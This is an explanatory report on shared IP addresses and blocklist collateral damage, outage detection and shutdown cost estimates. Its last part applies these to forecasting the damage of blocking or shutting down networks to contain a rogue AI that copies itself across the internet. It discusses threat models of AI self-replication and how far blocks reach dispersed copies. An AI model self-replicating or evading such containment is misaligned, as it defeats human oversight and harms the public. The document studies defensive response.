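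In July 2025 the method flagged only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses as shared, but they sent 41% of all IPv4 requests. Their share of requests rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025. The 1.6% is uncertain because the method also flagged up to 2% of addresses in networks where each subscriber should have had their own. Some of those addresses may really serve many users, such as on a café's Wi-Fi, but if most were flagged by mistake, a large part of the 1.6% could be too. The share of requests is more reliable, since a few wrongly flagged households would add little to it.

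### Who is most exposed?

Habib and colleagues measured how unevenly web requests are spread over visitors' addresses. They used a 0.1% sample of requests to Cloudflare on one day in February 2025, excluding bots. The sample covered about 196 million addresses in 198 countries. The busiest 5% of addresses sent 55% of the requests.

They gave each country a score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of requests that would have to move to other addresses for every address to send the same number. Zimbabwe scored 0.80, the United States 0.57 and Syria 0.29. In Zimbabwe, 5% of addresses sent 83% of the requests.

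None of the three explanations tested accounts for these differences. A dominant provider seemed to fit Seychelles, where a single address sent 84% of requests. But Syria and Cuba, where requests are spread most evenly, each have one provider that carries over 99% of them, while Zimbabwe's largest provider carries only 32%. Countries with more mobile use didn't have significantly higher scores, although those with less desktop use tended to have browsers concentrated on fewer addresses (a correlation of −0.42). The number of addresses allocated per person correlated only weakly with the scores for requests (0.19) and browsers (−0.15).

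Habib and colleagues infer that concentration depends on individual providers' technical choices. Nobody documents these choices for outsiders, and subscribers have no say in them. The researchers therefore conclude that the people most exposed to collateral damage "cannot be identified in advance".

A weakness of the score is that it measures how unevenly addresses are shared rather than how much. If every address in a country served 200 households, the country would score 0, just as it would if every household had its own address. Somalia may come close to the first case, since Hsu and colleagues found that 62% of its active addresses were massively shared. A weak correlation between the score and address allocation therefore doesn't show that scarcity has little to do with sharing. Giotsas and Fayed found that CGNAT was more common in countries with more users per address.

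The number of requests from an address is also an imperfect measure of how many people use it. One address sent 84% of the requests from Seychelles but had at most 16% of the country's different browser descriptions, so it probably didn't serve 84% of the users.

Mobile networks account for more address sharing in some regions than a worldwide correlation suggests. Hsu and colleagues found that, among internet providers, mobile networks produced 66% of the massively shared traffic in Africa, but 26% in North America and 20% in South America. Most of this traffic in the Americas therefore came from non-mobile networks, so fixed-line customers there may also share addresses.

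Habib and colleagues are right that a country's general characteristics are a poor guide to who is at risk. But a company with enough traffic can identify many shared addresses before anyone blocks them, as Cloudflare's program and the Fourier method both show. Fayed worked on both Cloudflare's program and the paper by Habib and colleagues. A small website that downloads a free blocklist doesn't have the traffic data to do this. Providers know exactly which of their addresses they share, and a standard published in May 2026 lets them announce it, but Hsu and colleagues say it isn't clear how widely providers will use it.

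Labels can also backfire. In a 2025 thread on the NANOG mailing list, *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting*, an operator reported that some service had suddenly begun flagging the company's addresses as VPNs or proxies. Most of the flagged addresses were each shared by 32 to 256 customers in the same subdivision. Other addresses shared by 256 customers were unaffected.

### Few sites, many people

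Hoang and colleagues counted websites and judged the damage from blocklists to be small. Almost half of the listed addresses they could match to a website hosted only one domain. Their five lists came from FireHOL, a firewall project that merges other maintainers' lists.

But the researchers could match only a small minority of the listed addresses to sites. One list contained 35,371 addresses that had recently taken part in password-guessing attacks. Only 816 of them (2.3%) hosted any site in the researchers' own data. Even with the largest collection they used, which had 2 billion names, they could match only 8,175 (23%).

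The other 27,196 addresses added nothing to the count of damaged sites. That may be correct, since a home computer or a CGNAT gateway normally hosts no websites, but the study doesn't count the people who use those addresses. If 1% of them were CGNAT addresses with 100 subscribers each, blocking the list would turn away about 27,000 subscribers without affecting any sites.

Even an accurate list can block people who sent no abuse. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023), which tested lists on networks with more than 100,000 machines, found that maintainers favour precision, even though this means missing much of the malicious traffic. Precision is measured by address, so a listing is correct if the address sent abuse, even if 999 of the 1,000 people behind it had nothing to do with it.

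### People cut off per infected device

A rough calculation shows how much the damage depends on sharing. Suppose that three people live in each household, and 1% of households have one infected device. A website blocks every address from which an infected device has attacked it. The table compares a home address with the two ends of the range that the operator on the NANOG list described:

| Households per address | Chance that the website blocks it | People cut off | Infected devices cut off, on average | People per infected device |
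|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 32 | 28% | 96 | 1.2 | 83 |
| 256 | 92% | 768 | 2.8 | 277 |

The last column is h × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ p, where n is the number of households per address, h is the number of people per household and p is the share of households infected. It can't exceed h ÷ p, which is 300 here, because a very crowded address also contains more infected devices.

The second column may matter more to subscribers. A subscriber with their own address has a 1% chance of losing access to the website, and only if a device in their household is infected. Sharing the address with 255 other households raises that chance to 92%, however careful the subscriber is.

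Blocking a home address causes more collateral damage if the provider reassigns the address. Suppose the provider gives it to a different household every day and the listing lasts three days, the average that Ramanathan and colleagues found for such addresses. The block then stops the infected device for one day and shuts out two uninvolved households, one on each of the next two days. Each day of blocking the device therefore causes nine person-days of lost access instead of three.

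The table may overstate how many attacks a block stops under CGNAT. If the provider spreads each subscriber's connections over eight addresses, blocking one address stops only about an eighth of the attacks, while everybody in the pool loses some connections.

The 1% figure is invented, and infections probably cluster in some networks. The people in the table lose access only to services that use the list, and some would never have visited those services. Nobody seems to have measured how many people with listed addresses try to reach a service and fail.

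Blocking IPv6 addresses can reduce the damage. Li and Freeman found that blocking single IPv6 addresses, or the /64 ranges that providers typically assign to one home, caught more abusive accounts and hit fewer innocent users than blocking IPv4 addresses. This doesn't always work, since Hsu and colleagues found a large American provider that shares even /64 ranges among its mobile subscribers. The method also requires users to have IPv6. About half of the massively shared IPv4 traffic comes from networks that offer IPv6, but in Africa, where such sharing is most common, less than 20% does.

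## Measuring outages as they happen and putting a cost on them

When a whole network or country drops off the internet, outsiders can usually tell within minutes, because traffic that normally arrives around the clock stops. Fast detection matters because many outages are short. Cloudflare counted 49 disruptions worldwide between July and September 2026, and 14 of them ended within an hour (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3*). Governments ordered 19 of the 49, and power failures caused 14. Working out the cost of an outage takes much longer, and often nobody attempts it.

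### Four signals of an outage

The two best-known public monitors are IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), run by a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and Cloudflare Radar, which publishes trends in Cloudflare's own traffic. APNIC's *IODA* (2024) explains how IODA works. Together, they rely mainly on four signals.

Networks announce their address ranges to each other through a protocol called BGP, and many also send copies to public collectors. IODA uses these copies to count the /24 ranges that at least half of the contributing networks have a route to. If a provider's routers fail, its ranges disappear from the count.

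In active probing, IODA sends pings (small packets that prompt a machine to reply) to addresses in millions of /24 ranges and records which ranges respond. This measures connectivity closer to homes and offices than routing data does.

A network telescope records the traffic sent to a block of unused addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, but infected and misconfigured machines do so constantly. IODA's telescope covers about 500,000 addresses and receives almost 10 gigabytes of this background traffic an hour. If traffic from a country suddenly stops, that country has probably lost its connection.

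Cloudflare Radar uses **requests to Cloudflare's CDN** to track how much traffic arrives from each country, region and network, and typically compares it with the week before. This is the closest of the four measures to what people are doing online.

| Signal | How quickly it shows an outage | Smallest area | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route announcements | New count every 5 minutes | Province or network | Filtering that leaves the routes in place |
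| Active probing | New round every 10 minutes | Province or network | Mobile phones, which rarely answer pings |
| Background traffic | Continuous recording | Province or network | Small countries, which send too little |
| CDN requests | Can show a 15-minute outage | Region or network | Services that don't use the CDN |

IODA also uses Google's figures for visits to its services, but these arrive at least two hours late. *Durbin* (2024) reports that earlier systems couldn't detect an outage of less than ten minutes in a single /24 range, and proposes a way to do so.

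When several signals fall together, IODA multiplies their scores, because they are unlikely to all give false alarms at once. IODA can still miss a large outage. On 8 February 2024, Pakistan's interior ministry ordered mobile networks to shut down for the national election. The active probing signal hardly changed because phones seldom answer pings. The telescope and Google signals clearly fell, but IODA's software didn't yet allow for their normal daily ups and downs, so it raised no alarm.

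National figures can also hide the severity of a regional outage. Lagonsin reports that during a ten-day shutdown in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2026, traffic from the region fell by 100%, while traffic from the whole country fell by no more than 30%.

Traffic monitors record far fewer shutdowns than campaigners do. The advocacy group Access Now and its partners counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 2025, according to Vodafone, while Cloudflare observed just over 180 disruptions of every kind. This is probably mainly because campaigners include blocked apps and local cuts, which may barely affect a country's total traffic.

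### How Iran looked online during a shutdown

On 28 February 2026, as American and Israeli strikes began, Iran imposed its second national shutdown of the year. Cloudflare (2026) reports in *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* that traffic from the country fell sharply from about 07:00 UTC, eventually to well under 1% of its previous level. But Iranian networks kept announcing about as many IPv4 addresses as before, so the shutdown would not have been visible from route announcements alone.

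Most of Iran's international traffic passes through a gateway run by one state company. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the company had its routers silently discard packets without withdrawing the routes. It did withdraw some routes in the 2019 shutdown, and the share of Iran's allocated IP address ranges visible from abroad fell from 85% to 55%. In 2026 the share stayed between 80% and 88%, which is normal for Iran.

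The same study, together with Cloudflare's data, shows how differently the signals behaved when Iran restored access on 26 May:

| Signal | Late in the shutdown | After restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated ranges announced | 85.9% | 86.1% |
| Ranges that answered probes | about 2% | about 10.5% |
| Traffic reaching Cloudflare, compared with before | under 1% | 40% the next day, later about 59% |
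| Machines found by internet-wide scans, compared with early January | 8% | 357% |

Each row would give a different impression of the recovery. The 10.5% figure understates connectivity because the researchers probed only one address in each range, and many working machines ignore such probes.

The 357% is an artifact of equipment at the gateway, which was sending replies on behalf of machines that didn't exist, including at addresses that no machine can use. These replies added about 3 million nonexistent machines to the count. Some of the networks that seemed to survive the shutdown had never been behind the gateway. For example, about 98% of the routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian content delivery network, went through other countries.

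Even the 59% figure depends on the baseline. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, points out that it matches the traffic Cloudflare saw in February, between the year's two shutdowns. Iran's traffic had fully recovered relative to February, but traffic that month was far from normal.

Aceto, Persico and Pescapè report in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) that the gateway began withdrawing Iran's IPv6 routes at 11:42 UTC on 8 January, almost five hours before IPv4 traffic began to fall. This gave some warning of the shutdown, but few users would have noticed, since IPv6 normally carried less than 1% of incoming traffic.

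People in Tehran and several other cities had been reporting local cuts since 29 December. National data didn't show these clearly, partly because CGNAT keeps outside monitors from seeing which neighbourhood has lost traffic. But Aceto and colleagues found that human traffic to Cloudflare had dropped to about 35% of its peak by 4 January, while the share from bots rose. A likely reason is that people give up on a bad connection while software keeps trying, though a public holiday on 2 January may have contributed.

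Services can also fail while a country's connections are working. In March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Sites hosted there became unreliable wherever their visitors were. Cloudflare detected this because its servers often failed to fetch pages from those data centres.

On 5 May, the registry for Germany's .de domain published invalid digital signatures. Resolvers that check signatures rejected every lookup of a .de name. Resolvers couldn't store the failed answers, so they kept repeating the lookups, and the number of lookups rose. A monitor that detects outages only from falling traffic would have missed this one.

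### From an outage to a cost

A simple formula for the cost of an outage is:

C = U × H × V × (1 − m)

U is the number of users affected, H is the number of hours, V is the value of an hour's access to one user, and m is the share of that value that people recover by postponing what they were doing or moving it elsewhere.

Take a real outage in Honduras in the third quarter of 2026. A power failure at a facility where networks connect to each other cut the country's web traffic by 63% for about three hours. Assume that Honduras has 6 million internet users, that the fall in traffic equals the share of users cut off, that an hour of access is worth $0.25, and that people recover half the value. Then:

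- U = 6,000,000 × 0.63 = 3.78 million users
- U × H = 3.78 million × 3 = 11.34 million user-hours
- C = 11.34 million × $0.25 × 0.5 = $1.4 million

Cloudflare measured the outage's size and length fairly well, but the last two inputs are guesses, and the estimate can vary twentyfold depending on them. If an hour is worth $0.10 and people recover 80% of the value, the cost is about $230,000. If it's worth $0.50 and they recover 20%, the cost is $4.5 million.

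Even the length of a shutdown can be uncertain. Aceto and colleagues say Iran's January shutdown lasted about ten days, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka say it lasted 17 days, from 8 to 25 January. An analyst quoted by WFMD put the cost at $37.4 million a day and more than $780 million in total, which implies about 21 days. At the same daily rate, a ten-day shutdown would have cost $374 million.

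### The COST and NetLoss calculators

The analyst's figure came from the Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST), which the monitoring group NetBlocks launched in 2018 with help from the Internet Society, a non-profit. COST adapts a method from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) describes the Brookings formula as combining the length of the shutdown, the size of the digital economy, the number of people online, and a multiplier for effects on other businesses. None of these terms subtracts activity that people postponed or moved.

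Tagat and colleagues think such estimates may be too high because it's unclear whether they account for other things that were hurting the economy at the time. They also found no document explaining exactly how COST applies the method, and wrote that its data were from 2021. All three worked for the Internet Society and were arguing for the approach used by its own calculator, NetLoss. But their criticism is reasonable, since governments often shut down the internet during wars and protests that would reduce output anyway.

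NetLoss tries to separate the two effects with a two-stage statistical model, which the Internet Society (2025) sets out in its methodology:

1. It predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns.
2. It estimates how GDP, unemployment and foreign investment vary with the predicted shutdowns, while allowing for inflation, education and other factors.

The model depends on the doubtful assumption that elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy only by making a new shutdown more likely. To support this for elections, Tagat and colleagues cite evidence from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but shutdowns are more common in poorer ones. When Tanzania cut off the internet during its election in October 2025, there were violent protests, which could have damaged the economy even without a shutdown. An earlier shutdown could also reduce investment for years.

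The calculator then uses this formula:

Impact = δ × 100 × Y × D × T

Here δ is the estimated effect of a day's shutdown, Y is daily GDP, D is the number of days, and T is the share of the year's shutdowns that were of the same type. The Internet Society's example is a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021, with GDP adjusted for local prices:

−0.0000085 × 100 × ($10.19 trillion ÷ 365) × 10 × 0.35 = −$83 million

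That is about 0.03% of India's output over the ten days. The last term is hard to justify, because if 70% of that year's shutdowns had been total instead of 35%, the formula would double the estimated cost of these ten days even though nothing about them had changed.

The research paper behind NetLoss, which used a slightly different version of the model, gives a far higher figure of $86.58 per person for each extra day of shutdown. Average GDP per person in its data is $21,677 a year, or about $59 a day, and only about $21 a day in countries that had a shutdown. A shutdown can do lasting damage, so its cost could exceed a day's GDP, but a cost four times as high isn't credible. The estimate probably still includes some harm caused by unrest rather than by the shutdown itself. It was also statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

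Seven outside reviewers examined the NetLoss method, and its developers ran standard diagnostic tests. But neither calculator appears to have been checked against losses that businesses recorded. Surveys would be one way to check them. In a World Bank survey of companies in Myanmar, more than a third said limited internet access had severely constrained their operations.

Estimates for Iran show how little agreement there is, even about a single country:

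- Iran's communications minister put the cost at $35.7 million a day, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare*.
- Afshin Kolahi of the Chamber of Commerce gave $30–40 million in direct losses and $70–80 million including indirect ones, in remarks quoted in ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026).
- Abbas Ashtiani, an industry official, gave $10–15 million a day according to Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, but $30–35 million according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026).

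Both reports of Ashtiani's remarks cite the same news agency and give a total of about $1 billion. Over the 53 days to 22 April, that is about $19 million a day, which is outside both ranges.

The minister's figure is within 5% of COST's, but this is weak support for either because the ministry hasn't explained its method, according to ASL19. The minister also said that about 10 million people have jobs that depend on being online, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). A loss of $35.7 million a day is only $3.57 for each of these workers, so either most were still earning or the estimate is too low.

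Iran's domestic network makes it especially hard to estimate what share of their activity people could recover. During the second shutdown, the network kept some local services running, so people could move part of their activity to those services. In the first days of the January shutdown, the authorities had also cut the domestic network. A cost per day from one shutdown may therefore be wrong for the other.

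### What a total in dollars leaves out

Phone calls can fail along with the internet. On 6 January 2026, Orange customers in Guinea couldn't make calls or get online for about three hours. An economic model would count a failed call for an ambulance during that time as at most a few cents of lost revenue for the phone company.

Subtracting postponed activity can miss harm in health care. If a hospital loses access to its patient records for a day and postpones an operation by a week, GDP for the year may be unchanged. The formula would count no loss from the delay, even if the patient's condition had worsened in the meantime.

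The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* warns that blocking encrypted connections can disrupt payment systems and the security codes people need to log in. When a pharmacy can't take cards, customers with cash still buy their medicine, and some of the others come back later. So total sales may hardly fall, even though a few people went without medicine they needed that day.

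Reporting these harms separately, as failed emergency calls, hospitals offline and hours without card payments, would be better than inventing a price for each. Phone companies, hospitals and banks would have to supply the figures, since none of the four outage signals contains them.

Counting the domain names affected by an outage can overstate or understate the harm. For the .de failure, the count would include every parked name and greatly overstate the harm, but when ChatGPT goes down, the count might be only one.

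Weighting each name by its usual visits from the affected country at that time of day would be a big improvement, and a CDN has the data to do it. But a poison-control centre's website would still get almost no weight.

### Mistaking several causes for one

IODA can't determine the cause of an outage from its data, so its staff ask local activists, journalists and network operators. On 27 June 2026, a power cut in Tanzania caused a drop in traffic that Ohlsen said looked nearly identical to the one during the government's shutdown the previous October.

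Timing and history can help identify the cause of an outage. Traffic from the Republic of Congo fell to almost nothing on the morning of its presidential election in March 2026 and stayed that low for about 60 hours. The government gave no explanation, but it had cut off the internet during the previous two elections, so another shutdown is by far the most likely cause.

People can also easily attribute several unrelated failures to a single cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the aviation regulator grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported that month that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack was responsible or that the outages were linked, although attention had turned to AI as a possible cause.

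There was an indirect connection, since organisations were hurrying to patch security flaws that AI had found, and rushed patches can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. Failures can therefore share a background condition even when no single attacker caused them all.

Outages sometimes cluster by chance. The 180 disruptions Cloudflare counted in 2025 average about 3.5 a week. If they were independent and equally likely at any time, the Poisson distribution gives a 6% chance of seven or more in a given week, or about three such weeks a year. Real outages cluster more, because one storm can disconnect several networks and Iraq shuts down the internet repeatedly during exams. A week with many outages is therefore weak evidence of a coordinated attack, and matching technical faults or a shared supplier would be much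 stronger evidence.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's own failure a year earlier is the nearest thing to an experiment in losing a shared provider. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a bug in the software that generates a file for its bot detection brought down many of its services. Roth reports in *Cloudflare shows internet outages aren’t a matter of if — but when* that X, ChatGPT, Spotify, Canva and an outage-tracking site all failed. Engineers had sent out a working version of the file by 14:30 UTC, and everything was back to normal by 17:06.

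Unlike a government shutdown, the outage had nothing to do with a war, protest or election, so an economist could be much more confident that it caused a sudden drop in sales. Tagat and colleagues make the same point about cables damaged by extreme weather, but leave such accidents for later research.

Cloudflare mostly measured its own traffic. TechRound reports that the company called the outage its worst since 2019 and said it had affected the majority of its core traffic. Cloudflare says it carries more than 20% of web traffic. If more than half of that was affected, the outage reached over 10% of the world's web traffic at its worst. This figure is rough because "affected" doesn't necessarily mean that every request failed, and it doesn't measure the share of people affected.

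Nobody appears to have published a count of the people who were turned away, or of the sales that businesses lost for good. Either would help estimate the cost of blocking a CDN's addresses. Researchers could compare online shops that used Cloudflare with similar shops that didn't, during the outage and over the following days.

Suppose shops on Cloudflare normally take $1 million in those hours but took only $400,000. Over the next two days they took $250,000 more than usual, while competitors that didn't use Cloudflare took an extra $150,000 during the outage. The immediate loss was $600,000 in sales, but customers postponed $250,000 of those purchases and made $150,000 of them elsewhere, so m is two-thirds. In the end, the affected shops lost $350,000 and the economy lost $200,000. Both figures are correct, and a report on the outage should specify which one it uses.

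The result wouldn't transfer directly to a deliberate block. The bug affected visitors worldwide for hours, whereas a block affects only the networks that apply it and may last for months. People can put off a purchase for a few hours much more easily than for months.

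## Estimating the damage of a network action against rogue AI

Researchers have proposed several ways to cut off a rogue AI that is spreading over the internet. They expect serious collateral damage, but the main proposals describe it without giving figures. Methods developed to study the blocking of pirated football streams and censorship could produce a usable forecast within hours for some kinds of block, but a forecast for other kinds, especially a general shutdown, would be little better than a guess.

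### What researchers have proposed

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a threat model called rogue replication. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites it among scenarios in which an AI copies itself to machines around the world and coordinates the copies online. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, looked for responses that the United States could carry out alone, worldwide and at short notice. One was to shut down the internet, which Vermeer considered doing in three ways:

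- **Routes:** The largest backbone networks would stop announcing their address ranges. The US government would need control of nearly all of these networks, and most are probably based abroad.
- **DNS:** The 12 organisations that run the DNS root servers would switch them off. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States.
- **Physical connections:** Crews would disconnect exchange points, where networks meet, and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, but disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

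Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to work reliably, and that at best they would contain the AI without removing it. Vermeer also predicts "massive economic harm" and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which services failed and for how long. Vermeer deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting off part of a network or a data centre's power.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes those local measures in a graded plan. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, which could affect billions of people. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

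Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures becomes justified once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would do. This could mean waiting too long. Suppose a rogue AI has done $1 billion of damage and will do another $50 billion unless it is stopped. A block would cost $5 billion and have an even chance of working. It would prevent $25 billion of damage on average, so there is no reason to wait until the AI has done $5 billion. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher does compare the cost with the threat, which is the better test. Both tests require a forecast of the damage from the response, and Gruetzemacher doesn't explain how to make one.

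The difficulty also depends on where the AI is running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments could monitor or restrict AI in data centres with existing technology, but that no working prototypes of such controls exist for personal computers.

### Forecasts for four kinds of action

The narrowest action is to **block a list of addresses** where somebody has found copies of the AI. If the addresses belong to servers, researchers can match them with domain names, as they did in Spain and Italy, to get a reasonable lower bound on the number of names affected. If they belong to hacked home computers, this method might find almost no names, so home internet providers would have to count the people affected.

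Before blocking anything, a provider could also apply the list in logging mode, which would let all traffic through but count how many subscribers connected to each listed address. Ten minutes of logging would give a far better estimate of how many people the block would affect than any list of domain names, though it would miss people who use a service only at night or once a month.

The damage from blocking a whole cloud network is harder to forecast. DNS data can show which websites depend on the network, but not which apps, payment terminals and medical devices do. There also seems to be no damage figure from Russia's cloud blocks in 2018 or Cloudflare's outage in 2025 on which to base a forecast. A forecast could therefore be fairly accurate about websites and still miss most of the harm.

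Blocking names has the most predictable effects, since anyone with a good list of names can check which ones a rule matches. It may also be the least useful. Vermeer points out that DNS exists mainly for people's convenience, so a capable AI might manage without it. Name blocks would be more useful against a website or service that the AI relied on.

For **a general shutdown**, the number of people affected is easy to estimate, but the cost isn't. Assume that 6 billion people use the internet, that an hour of access is worth $0.25 to each of them, and that they recover half of the value later or elsewhere. A day's shutdown would then cost:

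6 billion × 24 × $0.25 × 0.5 = $18 billion

With the same ranges for the last two inputs as in the Honduras example, the result is between about $3 billion and $58 billion. The world economy produces more than $300 billion a day, so even the highest figure is less than a fifth of daily output. This looks too low for a day on which many banks, ports and hospitals couldn't exchange data.

The formula probably fails at this scale because it adds up individual users' losses and counts every hour of an outage equally. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages, since supply chains depend on it. Past shutdowns are also a limited guide to the damage, because the rest of the world stayed online when Uganda and Iran each cut off the whole country in early 2026, according to Cloudflare. In a global shutdown, people would have far fewer places to move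 their activity to.

### How much of the target does a block reach?

A damage forecast is of little use without an estimate of how much of the target the block would stop. The closest model is in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (Chen, Bocovich and colleagues, 2026). Snowflake helps people in censored countries connect to the Tor anonymity network through proxies, which are volunteers' computers and phones that relay traffic. The proxies come and go constantly and are spread over many networks, as copies of a rogue AI might be.

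The researchers posed as ordinary users and repeatedly asked Snowflake for proxies over 48 days in May and June 2025. They collected 21,443 addresses in almost 1,000 networks. They ranked the networks by how often they appeared and estimated what a censor would gain and lose by blocking the top ones. To measure collateral damage, they looked up which of the world's million most popular domains were in each network.

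| Networks blocked | Observed proxies blocked | Top 100 domains affected | Top million domains affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | about 30% | none | 2.45% |
| Top 5% | over 50% | none | about 3.5% |

The top 5% is about 50 networks. Further down the ranking, the damage jumped when the list reached the big cloud companies. Adding Amazon raised the affected share of the top 100 domains from 1.37% to 5.48%, and adding Cloudflare later raised it from 8.22% to 17.81%. All four percentages match whole numbers of domains out of 73, so the researchers probably had usable addresses for only 73 of the 100. If so, Amazon added three domains and Cloudflare seven.

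The damage was low at first because most of the proxies ran on home connections. Internet providers' networks contained 83% of the proxies but less than 10% of the domains at every level of popularity. Hosting companies' networks contained 13% of the proxies and more than 80% of the domains.

A rogue AI might not be distributed like this. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres, so many of the copies could be in the networks where blocking would do the most collateral damage. A government that used the 3.5% figure as a forecast could be far too optimistic.

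Even for copies on home computers, the 3.5% figure excludes households that would lose internet access. Vodafone's German network alone accounted for 4,075 of the observed proxies. If a network like that had 10 million subscribers, blocking the whole network would cut off about 2,450 subscribers per proxy. Yet the study would count hardly any damage, because few popular websites run from people's homes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that blocking home providers causes other harm, such as broken connections between users' own devices, and leave it to future research. They collected estimates of how many people use each network, so a rough count of the people cut off should be possible.

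This omission may matter little to a censor, since people in one country seldom need to connect to homes in another, but it would matter a great deal to a government blocking its own country's providers.

The "over 50%" figure also covers only the proxies the researchers saw. Snowflake tends to give out stable, high-capacity proxies first, so the sample wasn't random. About 150,000 proxies of the more common type were available on a typical day, but the researchers collected only 13,152 addresses in the whole period. Officials looking for a rogue AI would have the same problem, because they could calculate a percentage only of the copies they had found.

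### Ten addresses out of a thousand

A hypothetical example shows which forecasting mistakes matter most. Suppose investigators have found copies of a rogue AI at 1,000 addresses, and the government wants to know how many websites would go offline if providers blocked all of those addresses.

| Addresses | Sites at each | Total sites | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 0.2% |
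| 90 | 200 | 18,000 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 95.5% |
| **1,000** | | **418,900** | **100%** |

Ten addresses account for 95% of the damage. This is less extreme than it may look, since real addresses range from one site to almost 10 million. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | New total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 900 addresses has twice as many sites | 419,800 | +0.2% |
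| Each of the 90 has twice as many | 436,900 | +4% |
| Each of the 10 has twice as many | 818,900 | +95% |
| Half the sites at the 10 are parked and don't count | 218,900 | −48% |
| The 10 all serve the same 40,000 sites | 58,900 | −86% |
| One of the 900 really has 10 million sites | 10.4 million | 25 times as many |

A forecaster can be very wrong about most of the list without changing the total much, so their time is better spent checking whether the sites at the ten crowded addresses are real and whether they overlap. The last row shows the most dangerous mistake, which an incomplete list of names makes more likely. If the list contains only one name for an address, the address looks like a single-site server even if it belongs to a big website builder. Looking up who owns each address would catch many of these cases.

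The forecaster has to check all 1,000 addresses, because a random sample would be quicker to check but could give a badly wrong estimate. A sample of 100 has a 35% chance of including none of the ten crowded addresses, in which case the estimate would be about 19,000 sites in total. If the sample included two of them, the estimate would be about 819,000. Checking every address is easy for a computer with an up-to-date table of names and addresses.

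Even a correct count of sites can also lead to the wrong priorities. Suppose the 400,000 sites at the crowded addresses get five local visits a day each, or 2 million in all, and one of the single-site addresses belongs to a bank with 2 million visits a day. The bank is only one of the 418,900 sites counted, but it gets as many visits as those 400,000 sites combined. Logging real connections for a few minutes would probably reveal this.

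### Measuring the damage as it happens

Once a block starts, officials can compare the forecast with what fails, but the damage figures will be late. If a government doubles the number of blocked addresses every half-hour and its figures are an hour old, the block is already four times as large as it was when the damage was measured. Blocks can grow quickly in practice, as in 2018, when Russia's first cloud blocks more than tripled in size in under two and a half hours.

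Many networks will have no test devices. Home volunteers can't test a hospital's connection to its patient records, and outside monitors may not notice that it has failed. A government could arrange for a panel of hospitals, pharmacies and banks to report by telephone or radio. If none of 50 randomly chosen hospitals reported a problem, the true share with problems could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. A sample of that size is enough to detect widespread damage, but it could miss a few isolated failures.

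Blocking a large company's network can also disable the tools for measuring the damage. When Cloudflare failed in November 2025, an outage-tracking site went down with it. Cloudflare's traffic data would be useful if providers blocked Amazon, but much less useful if they blocked Cloudflare itself, because its servers would record only a lack of visitors. A volunteer's device might be unable to upload its test results, and this would look to the people collecting the data as if nobody had run a test. At least one monitor should be able to collect and report results without using any of the networks on the blocklist.

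Some damage takes longer to appear. Vermeer notes that if the root servers stopped, resolvers could use stored records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Officials who checked in the first hour would find hardly any damage and might decide to keep going. Websites could have problems weeks later if their servers couldn't renew their security certificates. A pharmacy that can't order medicine may have enough in stock for several days.

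Officials would also have to work out which failures the block caused and which came from the AI or something else. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to know who was responsible. Uncertainty about the cause would also affect damage estimates, because an attacker might be taking services offline during the block.

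Starting the block at different times on different networks would help separate the damage it causes from other failures. Suppose 10 of a country's 20 providers, chosen at random, start at noon and the rest at 1 p.m. During that hour, the share of failed visits to sites that aren't targets rises from 2% to 9% at the first ten providers and from 2% to 5% at the others. Something other than the block presumably caused the 3-point rise at the providers that hadn't started yet. Subtracting those 3 points from the 7-point rise at the first ten gives an estimate of about 4 points for the block's effect. However, half the providers would leave the AI connected for another hour, which may be too long.

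### When the target moves

In October 2026, Ukrainian attacks damaged data centres of Yandex, a Russian search and cloud company, with an effect similar to blocking a whole cloud network. The case shows how easily people can misread live data and how quickly a target can move.

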